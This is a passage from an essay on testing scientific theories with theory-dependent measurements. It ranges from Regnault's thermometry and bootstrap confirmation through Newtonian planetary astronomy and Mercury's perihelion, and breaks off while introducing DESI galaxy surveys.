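Dividing the first equation by the second gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT. At constant pressure, a gas's volume is therefore proportional to its temperature, so the gas expands evenly as it warms. Laplace derived what is now the ideal gas law by reasoning about caloric, a substance that does not exist. His proof was no use to anyone who doubted his account of caloric, and nobody could measure c.

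### Regnault's test

Henri Victor Regnault, who was measuring the properties of steam for the French government, put the question of even expansion aside. In work published in 1847, he required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other when they are equally hot, as they must if that type shows the true temperature. Chang calls this comparability.

To test a type, Regnault built several thermometers that differed in some respect that ought not to matter. He marked each one separately at the freezing and boiling points of water, then heated them well beyond 100 degrees and compared the readings. For mercury he varied the glass. These are his results above 100 degrees, from the NYU notes, with the reading of an air thermometer at the head of each column:

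| Glass | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal | 150.40 | 201.25 | 253.00 | 305.72 | 360.50 |
| Ordinary glass | 149.80 | 199.70 | 250.05 | 301.08 | 354.00 |
| Green glass | 150.30 | 200.80 | 251.85 | – | – |
| Swedish glass | 150.15 | 200.50 | 251.44 | – | – |

In the last column, two mercury thermometers, both correctly marked at 0 and 100, differ by 6.5 degrees. They cannot both be right, whatever the temperature was, so the argument against mercury does not depend on the air thermometer. A defender of mercury could have declared one kind of glass the standard, but then the scale would have depended on a glassmaker's recipe.

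An air thermometer is a bulb of air joined by a thin tube to a pressure gauge. The experimenter holds the volume fixed and works out the temperature from the rise in pressure. Regnault varied the density of the air. In one comparison the air in one bulb had a pressure of 763 millimetres of mercury at the freezing point, and the air in the other had 583:

| Denser air | Thinner air | Size of the difference |
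|---|---|---|
| 95.57 | 95.57 | 0.00 |
| 155.99 | 155.82 | 0.17 |
| 212.25 | 212.27 | 0.02 |
| 239.17 | 239.21 | 0.04 |
| 281.07 | 280.85 | 0.22 |
| 339.68 | 339.39 | 0.29 |

*High Temperatures*, an early twentieth-century textbook, reports a harder trial in which one bulb held air about twice as dense as the other. The two thermometers' readings differed by at most 0.13 of a degree, at about 324 degrees. Air does so much better than mercury partly because it expands far more than its container. For each degree, mercury expands about seven times as much as glass, and air about 150 times as much.

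Gay-Lussac and Dalton had reported in 1802 that all gases expand by the same fraction, but Regnault found that this was only roughly true. Between freezing and boiling, the pressure of air at nearly five atmospheres rose proportionally about 1.2 per cent more than that of air at one atmosphere. If Regnault had assumed equal expansion, his dense-air thermometer would have read 101.2 in boiling water. He avoided this error by marking the freezing and boiling points on each thermometer separately, by experiment.

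Regnault's test relies on very little theory. Chang thinks its one essential assumption is that a real physical property has only one value in a given situation, which he calls the principle of single value. He doubts that logic or experience could justify this principle, but followers of Irvine, followers of Lavoisier and people who thought that heat was motion could all accept it, and they could all see that mercury had failed the test.

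Regnault still relied on mercury thermometers, which he had just discredited, to measure the temperature of the air in the thin tube. This air was cooler than the air in the bulb. Chang defends the choice on the grounds that the tube held little air and mercury thermometers hardly disagree at low temperatures. A rough calculation supports him. If the tube held 1 per cent of the air and the mercury thermometer was wrong by one degree, the calculated amount of air in the bulb would be wrong by about one part in 30,000, and a reading near 300 degrees by about 0.02 of a degree. The differences that ruled out mercury were hundreds of times larger. The final readings could also still have disagreed, whatever Regnault assumed about the tube.

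### What Regnault left open

Agreement among air thermometers does not show that air expands evenly. Suppose every air thermometer reads t²/100 when the true temperature is t. They would all be right at 0 and 100, and they would agree perfectly in between, though all would read 25 when the true temperature was 50. Regnault's result would have been improbable if the readings depended on the density of the air, so it is strong evidence that they hardly do. But it was about as probable under any smooth law of expansion that air follows at every density, so as evidence for even expansion in particular it has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Regnault also tested only up to about 340 degrees.

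Regnault was also lucky that the types of thermometer which passed his test roughly agreed with each other. If they had disagreed, he could not have chosen between them. Hydrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers stayed within about 0.2 of a degree of air thermometers, a difference he put down to experimental error. A sulphur dioxide thermometer diverged further, showing 317.73 degrees when an air thermometer showed 320.68.

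The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, admired Regnault's work but objected in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848) that a scale based on one particular substance is only "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He thought Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines offered a better basis. Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine gets from a given quantity of heat depends only on the temperatures between which the heat passes, not on whether the engine uses steam or air. Thomson proposed to define degrees so that a unit of heat passing down one degree would yield the same work anywhere on the scale.

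Carnot's theory treated heat as a substance that passes through an engine undiminished, as water passes over a mill wheel. Thomson soon gave this up, because James Joule convinced him that an engine turns some of the heat into work. In 1854 he adopted a different definition. If a perfect engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out Q₂ at T₂, then

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂.

Thomson's 1848 and 1854 definitions of temperature are both independent of any substance, but they give different scales. A reading of 200 degrees on the air thermometer corresponds to about 180 on the 1848 scale and very close to 200 on the 1854 scale. According to the NYU notes on a later chapter of Chang's book, Thomson chose the new definition partly because it nearly matched the air thermometer. So this agreement is not independent proof that the air thermometer had been right.

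Thomson and Joule added a way to correct the air thermometer. They forced gases through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature it went in, but real gases usually cool slightly, and the amount of cooling shows how far a gas departs from the ideal. From this they calculated that the air thermometer was off the absolute scale by less than half a degree at temperatures up to 300 degrees.

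These corrections look circular, since physicists needed temperatures to calculate them and had only the uncorrected thermometer to supply them. A method from 1887 that the notes credit to Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier shows why the circle does little harm. They wrote the law of a real gas as pv = (1 − φ)RT, where φ is a small correction:

φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³.

Here p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice. The formula for φ contains the unknown T, so one starts with the air thermometer's reading. At 300°C and standard pressure, φ is about 0.00013. An error of 0.4 degrees in the reading changes φ by about 0.2 per cent and the corrected temperature by less than a thousandth of a degree. One can then repeat the calculation with the corrected temperature. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. It could fail, because the procedure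 does not guarantee that the corrections will keep shrinking or that thermometers with different gases will give the same value.

Better instruments later showed that the corrections were necessary. Pierre Chappuis found that, between 0 and 100 degrees, nitrogen and hydrogen thermometers differ by about 0.01 degrees, and carbon dioxide and nitrogen thermometers by up to about 0.06. Regnault could not have detected these differences. At this level of precision, gas thermometers as a group fail his test too. *The Problem of Coordination* (2025) notes that the first international scale, adopted in 1889, therefore specified a particular gas, hydrogen at constant volume. Today metrologists start from the thermodynamic definition and correct real gases for their departures from it.

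### Using an instrument with a different theory

The most common answer to the circularity worry, Kosso's, is to use an instrument whose theory differs from the theory under test. Ian Hacking supported a similar view with the history of the microscope, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. When Ernst Abbe showed that diffraction is important to how a microscope works, the theory of the instrument changed a great deal. People still trusted the images because they could inject fluid into a cell or stain it and see whether it changed as they expected.

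Franklin considers a case where the theory being tested is also the one the instrument relies on. Someone wants to test whether objects expand when they get hotter, but has only a mercury thermometer, which works because mercury expands when it gets hotter. Franklin proposes calibrating it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which relies on pressure rather than expansion.

This works, although the separation is not perfect. The glass bulb of a gas thermometer also expands, so accurate readings require a small correction. Between 0 and 100 degrees, the bulb grows by about a quarter of 1 per cent, while the pressure rises by more than a third. A mistake about the glass could make a reading slightly wrong, but it could not make an iron bar appear to expand if it didn't.

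Measurements are better supported when several independent instruments agree. In 1733 Johann Georg Gmelin recorded temperatures in Siberia that were much too low because his mercury had frozen, which he didn't think was possible. Henry Cavendish later measured mercury's freezing point, but he had to assume that mercury contracts regularly down to that point. Claude Pouillet afterwards used an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which responds to temperature electrically. All these methods gave a freezing point of about −40°C. This agreement would have been a surprising coincidence if Cavendish's assumption or one of Pouillet's instruments had been badly wrong.

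Still, scientists can't keep finding new instruments to check the old ones forever. Experimenters checked mercury thermometers against air thermometers, but Regnault had used mercury to correct his air thermometer. Norton (2020) argues in *Circularity* that such circles are inevitable once we trace enough relations of support. And sometimes scientists have no independent instrument, as when astronomers have to measure the masses of planets using the law of gravity they are testing, or when only one kind of detector can detect a signal from colliding black holes.

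### Failing a test that uses the theory

Franklin's example is perhaps less of a threat to testing the law than it looks. Suppose the experimenter never calibrates the mercury thermometer. She puts it in a pan of water with an iron bar, lights the stove and watches the mercury rise. She could still find that the bar does not lengthen, because using the thermometer requires her to assume that mercury expands when heated, not that iron does.

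Harold Brown's "A Theory-Laden Observation Can Test the Theory" (1993) and Carrier's *Circles without circularity* (1989) defend a general version of this point. Clark Glymour had already tried, in *Theory and Evidence* (1980), to state exactly when using a theory in its own test guarantees that the theory will pass. He called his method bootstrap testing.

In *Bootstrapping and the Problem of Testing Quantitative Theoretical Hypotheses*, Gruenberg describes the circularity that Glymour wanted to escape. Testing a law about a theoretical quantity requires values of that quantity, which can't be obtained without the laws of the theory. Glymour proposes calculating the quantity from one set of measurements and using the result to predict another set.

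An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Take a bulb of air and a bulb of hydrogen, both sealed, and a theory that consists of two laws:

- H₁: at fixed volume, the pressure of the air is proportional to its absolute temperature.
- H₂: at fixed volume, the pressure of the hydrogen is proportional to its absolute temperature.

In melting ice, at an absolute temperature of 273, the air has a pressure of 100 units and the hydrogen 60. Both bulbs then go into a hot bath, where the air pressure rises to 150. By H₁, the bath temperature is 273 × 150/100 = 409.5. By H₂, the hydrogen pressure should therefore be 60 × 409.5/273 = 90. If the gauge shows 90, H₂ has passed a test that relied on H₁. The same calculation in reverse tests H₁ with the help of H₂. If the gauge shows 96, however, H₂ implies a bath temperature of 436.8, so the theory assigns the bath two different temperatures.

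With the air bulb alone, the experimenter could calculate 409.5 from 150 and then 150 from 409.5. The result would agree with the gauge whatever it showed, just as Michelson and Morley could have made any shift agree with the aether theory by calculating the length of their interferometer's arms from it. Glymour excludes such cases. Douven and Meijs restate his definition in *Bootstrap Confirmation Made Quantitative* (2006). Evidence confirms a theory if it supports each hypothesis of the theory with the help of others, and if some other possible result would have counted against that hypothesis in the same calculation. The evidence must also not count against any of the hypotheses, whichever parts of the theory one uses as help. At first Glymour let a hypothesis help in its own test, which philosophers later nicknamed "macho" bootstrapping, but he gave this up after criticism.

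Regnault's comparison of air and hydrogen had the same form as the example, and the same gap. If both pressures grew with the square of the absolute temperature, the air and the hydrogen would give the same wrong value for the bath. Douven and Meijs point out that an error in one hypothesis can always compensate for an error in another, and they recommend testing each hypothesis in as many different ways as possible. Thomson's definition helped with thermometers because it brought in heat engines, and there was no obvious reason why those would share an error with gases.

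The main objection to Glymour's account is that it gives credit to hypotheses that the evidence has nothing to do with. Christensen (1983), in *Glymour on Evidential Relevance*, uses Kepler's laws of planetary motion. The first two describe how any single planet moves. The third requires a certain ratio, which involves the planet's period and its distance from the Sun, to be the same for every planet. Observing one planet should not be able to confirm the third law, because there is nothing to compare the ratio with. But two odd statements follow logically from the three laws together:

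- If Mars obeys the first two laws, then Jupiter's ratio equals that of Mars.
- If Mars does not obey the first two laws, then Jupiter's ratio is twice that of Mars.

The second statement follows only because the theory rules out its "if" part. Using both statements, an astronomer can observe Mars alone, "calculate" the ratio for Jupiter, and get a result that could agree or disagree with the third law. This meets Glymour's conditions, so the third law gains support from observing a single planet.

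Glymour, in *Revisions of Bootstrap Testing*, conceded the same year that such examples made his formal definition untenable, though he thought he could repair it. Christensen, in *The Irrelevance of Bootstrapping*, argued in 1990 that the revised account still fails. In his earlier paper, he had argued that the problem arises because logic alone cannot settle which evidence is relevant to which law. Anyone who believes the odd statement about Jupiter's doubled ratio does so only because they believe Kepler's laws, so nobody should use it to test them. But a list of a theory's consequences does not show which statements a scientist believes for their own sake and which only because they follow from other beliefs.

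This seems right, and it means Glymour did not find a general rule for dividing the credit when a theory passes a test. But it does not protect a failed theory from refutation. If the hydrogen gauge shows 96 and the gauges are working properly, H₁ and H₂ cannot both be true. The two bulbs cannot show which law is wrong, but a third bulb, filled with nitrogen, might help.

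## Planetary orbits: two centuries of testing gravity while assuming it

Astronomers cannot weigh a planet directly. From Isaac Newton's time until spaceflight, they used Newton's law of gravity to infer the planets' masses from motions in the solar system. They then tested the law using orbits calculated from those masses.

According to the law, which Newton published in 1687, any two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. If a light body circles a heavy one of mass M at distance a in time T, it follows that

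GM = 4π²a³/T²,

where G is a constant. Jupiter's moon Callisto circles Jupiter at 1.883 million kilometres in 16.69 days, and Jupiter circles the Sun at 778.5 million kilometres in 4,333 days. Dividing one equation by the other gives the mass of Jupiter as a fraction of the Sun's:

(1.883/778.5)³ × (4,333/16.69)² ≈ 1/1,050.

Venus has no moon, so astronomers inferred its mass from a small irregularity in the motion of Mars, which they attributed to the pull of Venus.

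This is less circular than it sounds, because a mass for Jupiter calculated from Callisto's orbit must also give the right periods for Jupiter's other moons and the right disturbance of Saturn's orbit. The philosopher George Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, adds that the observations themselves did not depend on a theory of gravity. Astronomers recorded directions in the sky and corrected them for effects such as the bending of light in the air. Before relativity, none of these corrections relied on a theory of gravity.

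However, as Smith points out, orbits before the twentieth century gave no real evidence for one part of the law, that a body's pull is proportional to its own mass. If Jupiter pulled twice as hard per kilogram as the Sun does, astronomers would have recorded twice its true mass, and the calculated orbits would have been almost exactly the same. For this one claim, the orbits were like the interferometer without a wooden rod, and physicists had to test it in the laboratory by varying the attracting masses.

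### What a failed prediction refutes

Duhem argues in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that Newton's law of gravity contradicts Kepler's laws of planetary motion, though textbooks often present it as a generalisation of them. If every body attracts every other, the planets disturb one another and none of them moves exactly in an ellipse. Newton knew this, and wrote that calculating all these motions at once exceeds "the force of any human mind". Astronomers could only approximate the orbits, and they had to decide which forces to include.

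A failed prediction might therefore have many causes besides an error in the law of gravity. The theory T and the other assumptions A₁ to Aₙ together imply an observation O. For a planet, these assumptions include the masses, the starting position, the accuracy of the clock and the mathematics, and that no other force matters. If astronomers do not observe O, then at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ is false, but logic alone does not show which.

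This is Duhem's thesis. He illustrated it with Newton's theory that light consists of small projectiles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. François Arago, who had suggested the test, expected it to decide the nature of light. Duhem answered that it showed only that Newton's system of optics was wrong somewhere. The mistake might lie in what Newton assumed about the forces between the projectiles and the water. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot take a patient apart as a watchmaker does a watch, and has to guess the cause of the trouble from symptoms that affect the whole body.

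Grünbaum and others took Duhem to mean that one can save any hypothesis by changing another assumption. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, rightly argues that this does not follow. Another assumption may be to blame, but there may be no believable replacement for it that gives the observed result.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos was more pessimistic, and used an imaginary story in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* to show why. A small planet strays from the path a physicist calculated from Newton's theory. The physicist proposes that an unknown planet is pulling it, one too small for existing telescopes to detect. Astronomers build a bigger telescope and find nothing. He proposes that a cloud of dust hides the planet. A satellite finds no cloud, so he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Another satellite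 finds no field. Either he thinks of another excuse, or everyone forgets the matter. None of these failures is counted against Newton's theory, although finding the planet, the cloud or the field would have been counted as a triumph for it.

Lakatos concluded that even the most admired theories may rule out no observable event on their own. They rule one out only on the assumption that nothing else interferes, and a defender can always give up that assumption.

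The physicist in the story can always find another excuse, but his confidence in Newton's theory should fall. Suppose he starts with a probability of 95 per cent that the theory is true and 50 per cent that some unknown body disturbs the planet. If the theory is true, the planet strays only if there is such a body, so the probability of a deviation is one half. Suppose that probability is close to 1 if the theory is false. The deviation then has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, which lowers the theory's probability only to about 90 per cent, while the probability of an unknown body rises from 50 to 95 per cent. He is therefore right to look for the body. But if a search with an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a body finds nothing, the theory's probability drops to 76 per cent, and if a second, independent search of the same quality also fails, it drops to 42 per cent. These numbers are invented,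 but the example shows that scientists can learn from failure even if Duhem's thesis is true.

### Neptune

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. By the mid-1840s it was about 120 arcseconds (one thirtieth of a degree) from its calculated position. Jupiter and Saturn disturb Uranus by more than this, so the deviation stood out only after astronomers had subtracted the two planets' effects. One suggestion was that the inverse-square law becomes inexact beyond Saturn. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England assumed instead that the law holds and that an eighth planet was pulling Uranus, and each calculated where that planet should be. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

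A planet placed at random along the zodiac would lie that close about once in 180 times. But Le Verrier and Adams were also lucky. According to Smith, both gave Neptune far too elongated an orbit and far too large a mass. They got the direction right mainly because the observations happened to cover the years around 1821, when Uranus passed Neptune.

Up to this point, Le Verrier had behaved like the physicist in Lakatos's story. But astronomers could check Neptune independently of Uranus. It showed a disc in the telescope, it had a moon from which they calculated its mass afresh, and it slightly disturbed Saturn. Lakatos thought that history counts against any rule that would have made astronomers give up Newton at the first failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts his objection that simple versions of Popper's view make too many scientists look irrational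 for keeping theories that those versions count as refuted.

### Mercury

Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slowly round the Sun. Seen from the Earth, it advances by about 5,600 arcseconds a century, mostly because of a slow wobble of the Earth's axis. In 1895 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb subtracted the effect of the wobble and got 575.1 arcseconds. He calculated that the pull of the other planets accounted for 531.7, which left 43.4 arcseconds a century with no known cause. Le Verrier had announced the discrepancy in 1859, putting it at about 38 arcseconds.

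Astronomers tried the remedy that had worked for Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor reported seeing it cross the Sun, and Le Verrier believed him, but others searched for decades without confirming it. Newcomb examined the more plausible alternatives. Measurements of the Sun's disc did not show the flattening needed to move Mercury's perihelion. Most proposals for unseen matter near the Sun failed because the matter would have changed the orbits of Venus, the Earth or Mars in ways that astronomers did not observe.

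Asaph Hall suggested in 1894 that the law itself was slightly wrong. Newton had shown that if the force varies as the nth power of the distance, a planet in a nearly circular orbit travels

360°/√(3 + n)

from one perihelion to the next. For n = −2 this is exactly 360°, so the perihelion stays where it is. With n = −2.00000016, the planet has to travel about 0.104 arcseconds farther each time. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which gives the missing 43 arcseconds. Newcomb used this correction in his tables. But the same exponent would move the nearest point of the Moon's orbit by about 140 arcseconds a century, and in 1903 Ernest Brown showed that the Moon's motion allows at most a quarter of the change that Hall needed. Unseen matter returned in 1906, when Hugo von Seeliger attributed the discrepancy to the dust that glows faintly along the zodiac after sunset. Many astronomers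 accepted this for a time.

In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated the advance from his new theory of gravity, general relativity. To a very good approximation, it adds

6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²))

radians per orbit to Newton's result, where M is now the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance and e a measure of how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43.0 a century. Einstein had no constant that he could adjust to get this number. Two years earlier he had tried the same calculation with a preliminary version of the theory and got 18.

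The other inner planets provide a further comparison. These are the advances in arcseconds per century that Newton's theory leaves unexplained, next to what Hall's exponent and relativity add:

| Planet | Unexplained, Newcomb 1895 | Hall's exponent | General relativity | Unexplained, later values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.4 ± 2.1 | 43.4 | 43.0 | 43.1 ± 0.45 |
| Venus | 10.6 ± 36.5 | 17.0 | 8.6 | 8.4 ± 4.8 |
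| Earth | 6.9 ± 7.8 | 10.5 | 3.8 | 5.0 ± 1.2 |
| Mars | 9.0 ± 3.8 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Hall's exponent fitted Newcomb's figures for all four planets, while relativity missed his figure for Mars by twice the stated uncertainty. Anyone who judged only by agreement with the planets would have preferred the exponent in 1915. The Moon's motion had already ruled it out, and better measurements of the Earth and Mars later did too.

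The 43 arcseconds can support Einstein's theory even though calculating them required Newton's. They are what remains after subtracting 531.7, which Newcomb had calculated from Newton's law. Einstein had required his theory to agree closely with Newton's wherever gravity is weak and changes little, so relativity alters the 531.7 by much less than the error of observation. Smith compares this to how Regnault measured departures from the ideal gas law with a thermometer based on that law.

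### Testing a theory by looking for what it left out

Uranus and Mercury are the famous cases, but small discrepancies between theory and observation were normal. Smith finds that in the three centuries after Newton, astronomers knew of no discrepancies during only one short period, from 1788 until the problem with Uranus's orbit appeared. If every discrepancy had refuted the theory, it would not have lasted long enough to be useful.

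In Smith's view, astronomers were not really asking whether the planets were where the theory put them. A calculated orbit describes how a planet would move *if* no forces acted except those in the calculation, and everyone knew that the list was incomplete. They were asking what else made a difference. Their work went round in a loop:

1. They calculate an orbit from the theory and all the causes they know.
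2. They compare it with observation and look for a discrepancy with a clear pattern.
3. They look for a physical source, which must be compatible with the theory and must show itself in some way besides the discrepancy it was meant to explain.
4. They put the source into the calculation, with all its other effects, and usually find a smaller discrepancy.

The source of a discrepancy can also lie in the known planets. In the eighteenth century, Jupiter and Saturn kept drifting from their calculated positions. Newton had expected them to disturb each other in a cycle of about 19 years, the time between their meetings on the same side of the Sun. But five of Jupiter's years last almost exactly as long as two of Saturn's, 59.3 of our years against 58.9. So for centuries most of their meetings fall in the same half of their orbits, where small asymmetries in the distance between them keep adding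 up. In 1785 Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a cycle of nearly 900 years, which moves Saturn by up to a degree. He had found that the known shapes and positions of the two orbits mattered in a way nobody had noticed.

The source does not have to be gravity, either. Newton could account for only half of the motion of the Moon's perigee, the point in its orbit nearest the Earth, and seems to have suspected that the Earth's magnetism produced the rest. He kept treating the strength of the magnetism as unknown rather than calculating it from the missing half, which would have guaranteed agreement. Alexis Clairaut later proposed adding a term to the law of gravity, but in 1749 he found that the missing half came from terms everyone had left out of the approximation.

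After that success, Leonhard Euler declared that when calculations and observations disagreed, one would be "always justified in doubting the correctness of the calculations" and not the theory. If astronomers had followed this rule, they would have protected the theory from refutation. The theory remained open to refutation because they required independent evidence for any mass proposed to explain a discrepancy. A planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, for example, should also have been visible during an eclipse and have affected the motion of Venus.

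### The Earth as a bad clock

Smith's best example concerns the Moon. In 1919 Brown completed a theory of its motion that he and George William Hill had developed, with more than 1,400 terms calculated from gravity. The theory still did not match observations, so Brown added a term with no physical explanation, which he called the Great Empirical Term. Without it, the Moon's observed position differed from the calculated one by up to about 15 arcseconds, in a cycle of roughly 225 years.

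Brown thought an unknown force might be acting on the Moon, or the Earth might be turning unevenly. Astronomers told the time by the Earth's rotation, so if the Earth turned more slowly, everything in the sky would appear to move faster.

These explanations have different consequences for the planets. A force on the Moon would not give Mercury a discrepancy with the same pattern in time, whereas a bad clock would affect every body in proportion to its angular speed. The Moon moves about 13.2 degrees a day, or 0.55 arcseconds every second, so 15 arcseconds correspond to a clock error of about 27 seconds. With that error, Mercury, which goes round the Sun at 4.1 degrees a day, should be off by about 4.7 arcseconds, and the Sun, which appears to move about 1 degree a day, by only about 1.1.

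In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones scaled up the small deviations of Mercury and the Sun from their calculated motions by these ratios, and the results followed the Moon's curve. Venus showed a comparable match. He concluded that the Earth's rotation fluctuates, and in 1950 astronomers replaced time based on the Earth's rotation with time based on the motions of the solar system. Atomic clocks later confirmed that the rotation is irregular.

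This test could easily have failed. Spencer Jones could see the match only after subtracting hundreds of gravitational effects, and for many of them a serious mistake would have hidden or distorted it. His result therefore supported those earlier calculations as well as the new claim about the Earth. Smith argues that it made the evidence for gravity stronger than if Brown's theory had fitted from the start. Astronomers adjust masses and orbits to get the best fit, so some of a calculation's agreement with the data may come from the adjusting, but nobody had adjusted the theory of the Moon to make its errors match those of Mercury.

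Spencer Jones had to correct Mercury's orbit for relativity first, so he was no longer testing Newton's theory alone. Relativity gives practically the same results as Newton's theory for Neptune's pull on Uranus and for the long cycle of Jupiter and Saturn, so the likelihood ratio between the two theories is almost exactly 1 for each of these successes. The successes are powerful evidence against theories on which the agreement would be a coincidence, but practically none against a rival whose predictions nearly match Newton's in the solar system. Smith accepts this limit. Gravity in the solar system is unusually weak and steady, and before 1900 nobody could have known that this made the evidence unrepresentative.

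### When has the search failed?

On Smith's account, Newton's theory fails if no acceptable source exists for a discrepancy, but the search for one can always continue. Fifty-six years passed between Le Verrier's announcement and Einstein's calculation, and Seeliger's dust hypothesis still had supporters near the end of that period. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, wrote that even if Mercury refuted Newton's theory, "only Einstein's theory made us reject it". Though made long before Smith's essay, this remark is a serious objection to the idea that failure to find a source refutes a theory by itself.

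Smith concedes much of this. He agrees that Mercury's resistance to explanation did not alone reveal the limits of Newton's theory, and he quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's observation that no single discrepancy "waves a flag" to announce that it is important. At the time, the motions of the Moon and of Halley's and Encke's comets also showed unexplained discrepancies. Some discrepancies had no physical cause. Newcomb found one in the orbit of Venus that was three times its probable error, and Harold Jeffreys held it against general relativity because Einstein could not account for it. It disappeared when R. L. Duncombe recalculated the orbit in the 1950s. In 1993 Myles Standish used a better value for Neptune's mass and a corrected orbit to remove small deviations of Uranus that had set astronomers looking for yet another planet.

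So astronomers had good reason to be patient, and there was no date at which patience became unreasonable. This weakens Smith's claim to have found a clear test, but it does not make the theory safe. Lakatos distinguished refuting a theory from rejecting it, and people may sensibly keep using a theory they know is in trouble if they have no better one. In the real case, unlike in Lakatos's story, excuses also became harder to find, because each new proposal had to fit everything astronomers had already established about the other planets and the Moon. The discrepancy also remained in public view. Newcomb published it with its uncertainty, first in a list of four, where Einstein could use it.

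### Can evidence pass from Newton to Einstein?

Einstein's use of Newcomb's figure seems open to Kuhn and Feyerabend's objection that rival theories share no neutral language. The word "mass", for example, changes its meaning. For Newton, a body's mass is the same at every speed. In the version of relativity they discussed, it grows with speed v, from m₀ at rest to m₀/√(1 − v²/c²). (Physicists now usually keep the word for m₀, but this does not affect the argument.)

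Franklin answers with an experiment that people can carry out without using the word "mass". They put a compressed spring between two balls from a set, let it expand, and measure how fast each ball moves away. They repeat this until they find a pair whose speeds are equal. A follower of Newton will say that these balls have the same mass, and a follower of Einstein that they have the same rest mass, but both will choose the same pair. The experimenters then leave one ball at rest, shoot the other at it so that the two collide without losing energy, and measure the angle between the balls' paths afterwards.

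Newton's mechanics predicts that the balls move off at right angles to each other after any collision that is not exactly head-on. Let **V** be the velocity of the incoming ball and **v₁** and **v₂** the velocities afterwards. Since the masses are equal, conservation of momentum gives **V** = **v₁** + **v₂**, and conservation of energy gives V² = v₁² + v₂². Squaring the first equation gives V² = v₁² + v₂² + 2**v₁**·**v₂**. The last term must therefore be zero, so the paths are perpendicular.

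In relativity the angle is smaller. Take the symmetric case, in which both balls leave at the same angle θ to the original direction, and let γ = 1/√(1 − V²/c²). In units of one ball's energy at rest, the total energy is γ + 1, and each ball carries away half. A ball with energy g in these units has momentum √(g² − 1), in units of m₀c. Conservation of momentum along the original direction then requires

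√(γ² − 1) = 2 cos θ √(((γ + 1)/2)² − 1),

which simplifies to

tan²θ = 2/(γ + 1).

At low speeds γ is close to 1, so θ is close to 45° and the total is close to the familiar 90°. At γ = 2, or 87 per cent of the speed of light, θ is 39.2° and the total is about 78°. Billiard balls are far too slow to show the difference, but physicists have measured the angle for colliding protons and found that it is less than 90°.

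A determined Newtonian can only argue that the collision lost energy, which would also bring the angle below 90° in Newton's mechanics. The two sides calculate energy differently, so they might disagree about whether any was lost. But they can still decide between the theories by measuring the balls' speeds, using the same clocks and distances. If the balls leave at 39.2° each, Newton's law of momentum implies that they move at 56 per cent of the speed of light, whether or not energy is lost, while relativity predicts 75 per cent.

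Feyerabend came close to admitting as much. Franklin quotes a passage in which Feyerabend says that relativists will describe certain experiments in their own terms and find that the results support relativity, while classical physicists will describe the same experiments in classical terms and find that the results undermine classical mechanics. If both sides reach the same verdict, they do not need a shared vocabulary to compare the theories.

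Smith adds that much of what astronomers had learned by using Newton's theory survived its replacement. Neptune still pulls Uranus off course, and the shapes of Jupiter's and Saturn's orbits still produce the 900-year cycle. Every effect in the old calculations has a counterpart in Einstein's theory, equal to it within the accuracy of the observations. Stan and Smeenk, in *Theory, Evidence, Data*, conclude more generally that a line of evidence can outlast a change of theory if the relationships between quantities it relied on still hold approximately in the new one. According to Smith, Kuhn conceded the history to him in conversation, including that Einstein wanted Newton's theory as a limiting case mainly so that the evidence for Newton's theory would carry over.

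Einstein's success in explaining the 43 arcseconds gave astronomers a new reason to trust the 531.7 that Newcomb had calculated from Newton's law. This outcome was not guaranteed. Einstein might have found that no theory could both account for the 43 arcseconds and preserve the earlier results, or relativity might have implied that some of the causes astronomers had identified made no difference.

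## Galaxy maps: assuming a model of the universe and finding evidence against it

Nineteenth-century astronomers could record where Mercury was in the sky without assuming anything about gravity. Cosmologists who map galaxies need a theory much earlier, because they must assume a model of how the universe has expanded to turn their observations into a map. They then use the map to test the same model. Even so, the largest such project, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), has produced evidence against the model its team assumed.

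DESI is an instrument on a telescope at Kitt Peak in Arizona. Its robots point 5,000 optical fibres at chosen galaxies and quasars (the very bright centres of some distant galaxies), and spectrographs split the light from each one into its colours. The spectrum gives the redshift, z. The universe has stretched by a factor of 1 + z since the light set out, so at redshift 1 everything was half as far apart as it is now. For each galaxy, the team records two angles that give its position on the sky and a redshift, but no distance.

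The model under test is ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology. It applies general relativity to a universe that today consists of about 5 per cent ordinary matter, 25 per cent cold dark matter (which gives off no light) and 70 per cent dark energy. Dark energy is the name for whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up. In ΛCDM it is Einstein's cosmological constant, Λ, whose density is the same everywhere and never changes. In the main rival to this view, the density changes over time.

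### A ruler made by sound

For its first few hundred thousand years, the universe was filled with a hot gas in which light and ordinary matter moved together and carried sound waves. When the light separated from the matter, the waves stopped, leaving slightly more matter at the distance they had travelled. That distance has since grown with the universe to about 147 megaparsecs, or 480 million light years, so galaxies are a little more likely to lie that far apart than somewhat nearer or farther. Cosmologists call this pattern baryon acoustic oscillations, and it shows up only in the statistics of very large numbers of galaxies. DESI's second data release provided more than 14 million galaxies and quasars for measuring it, from three years of observations.

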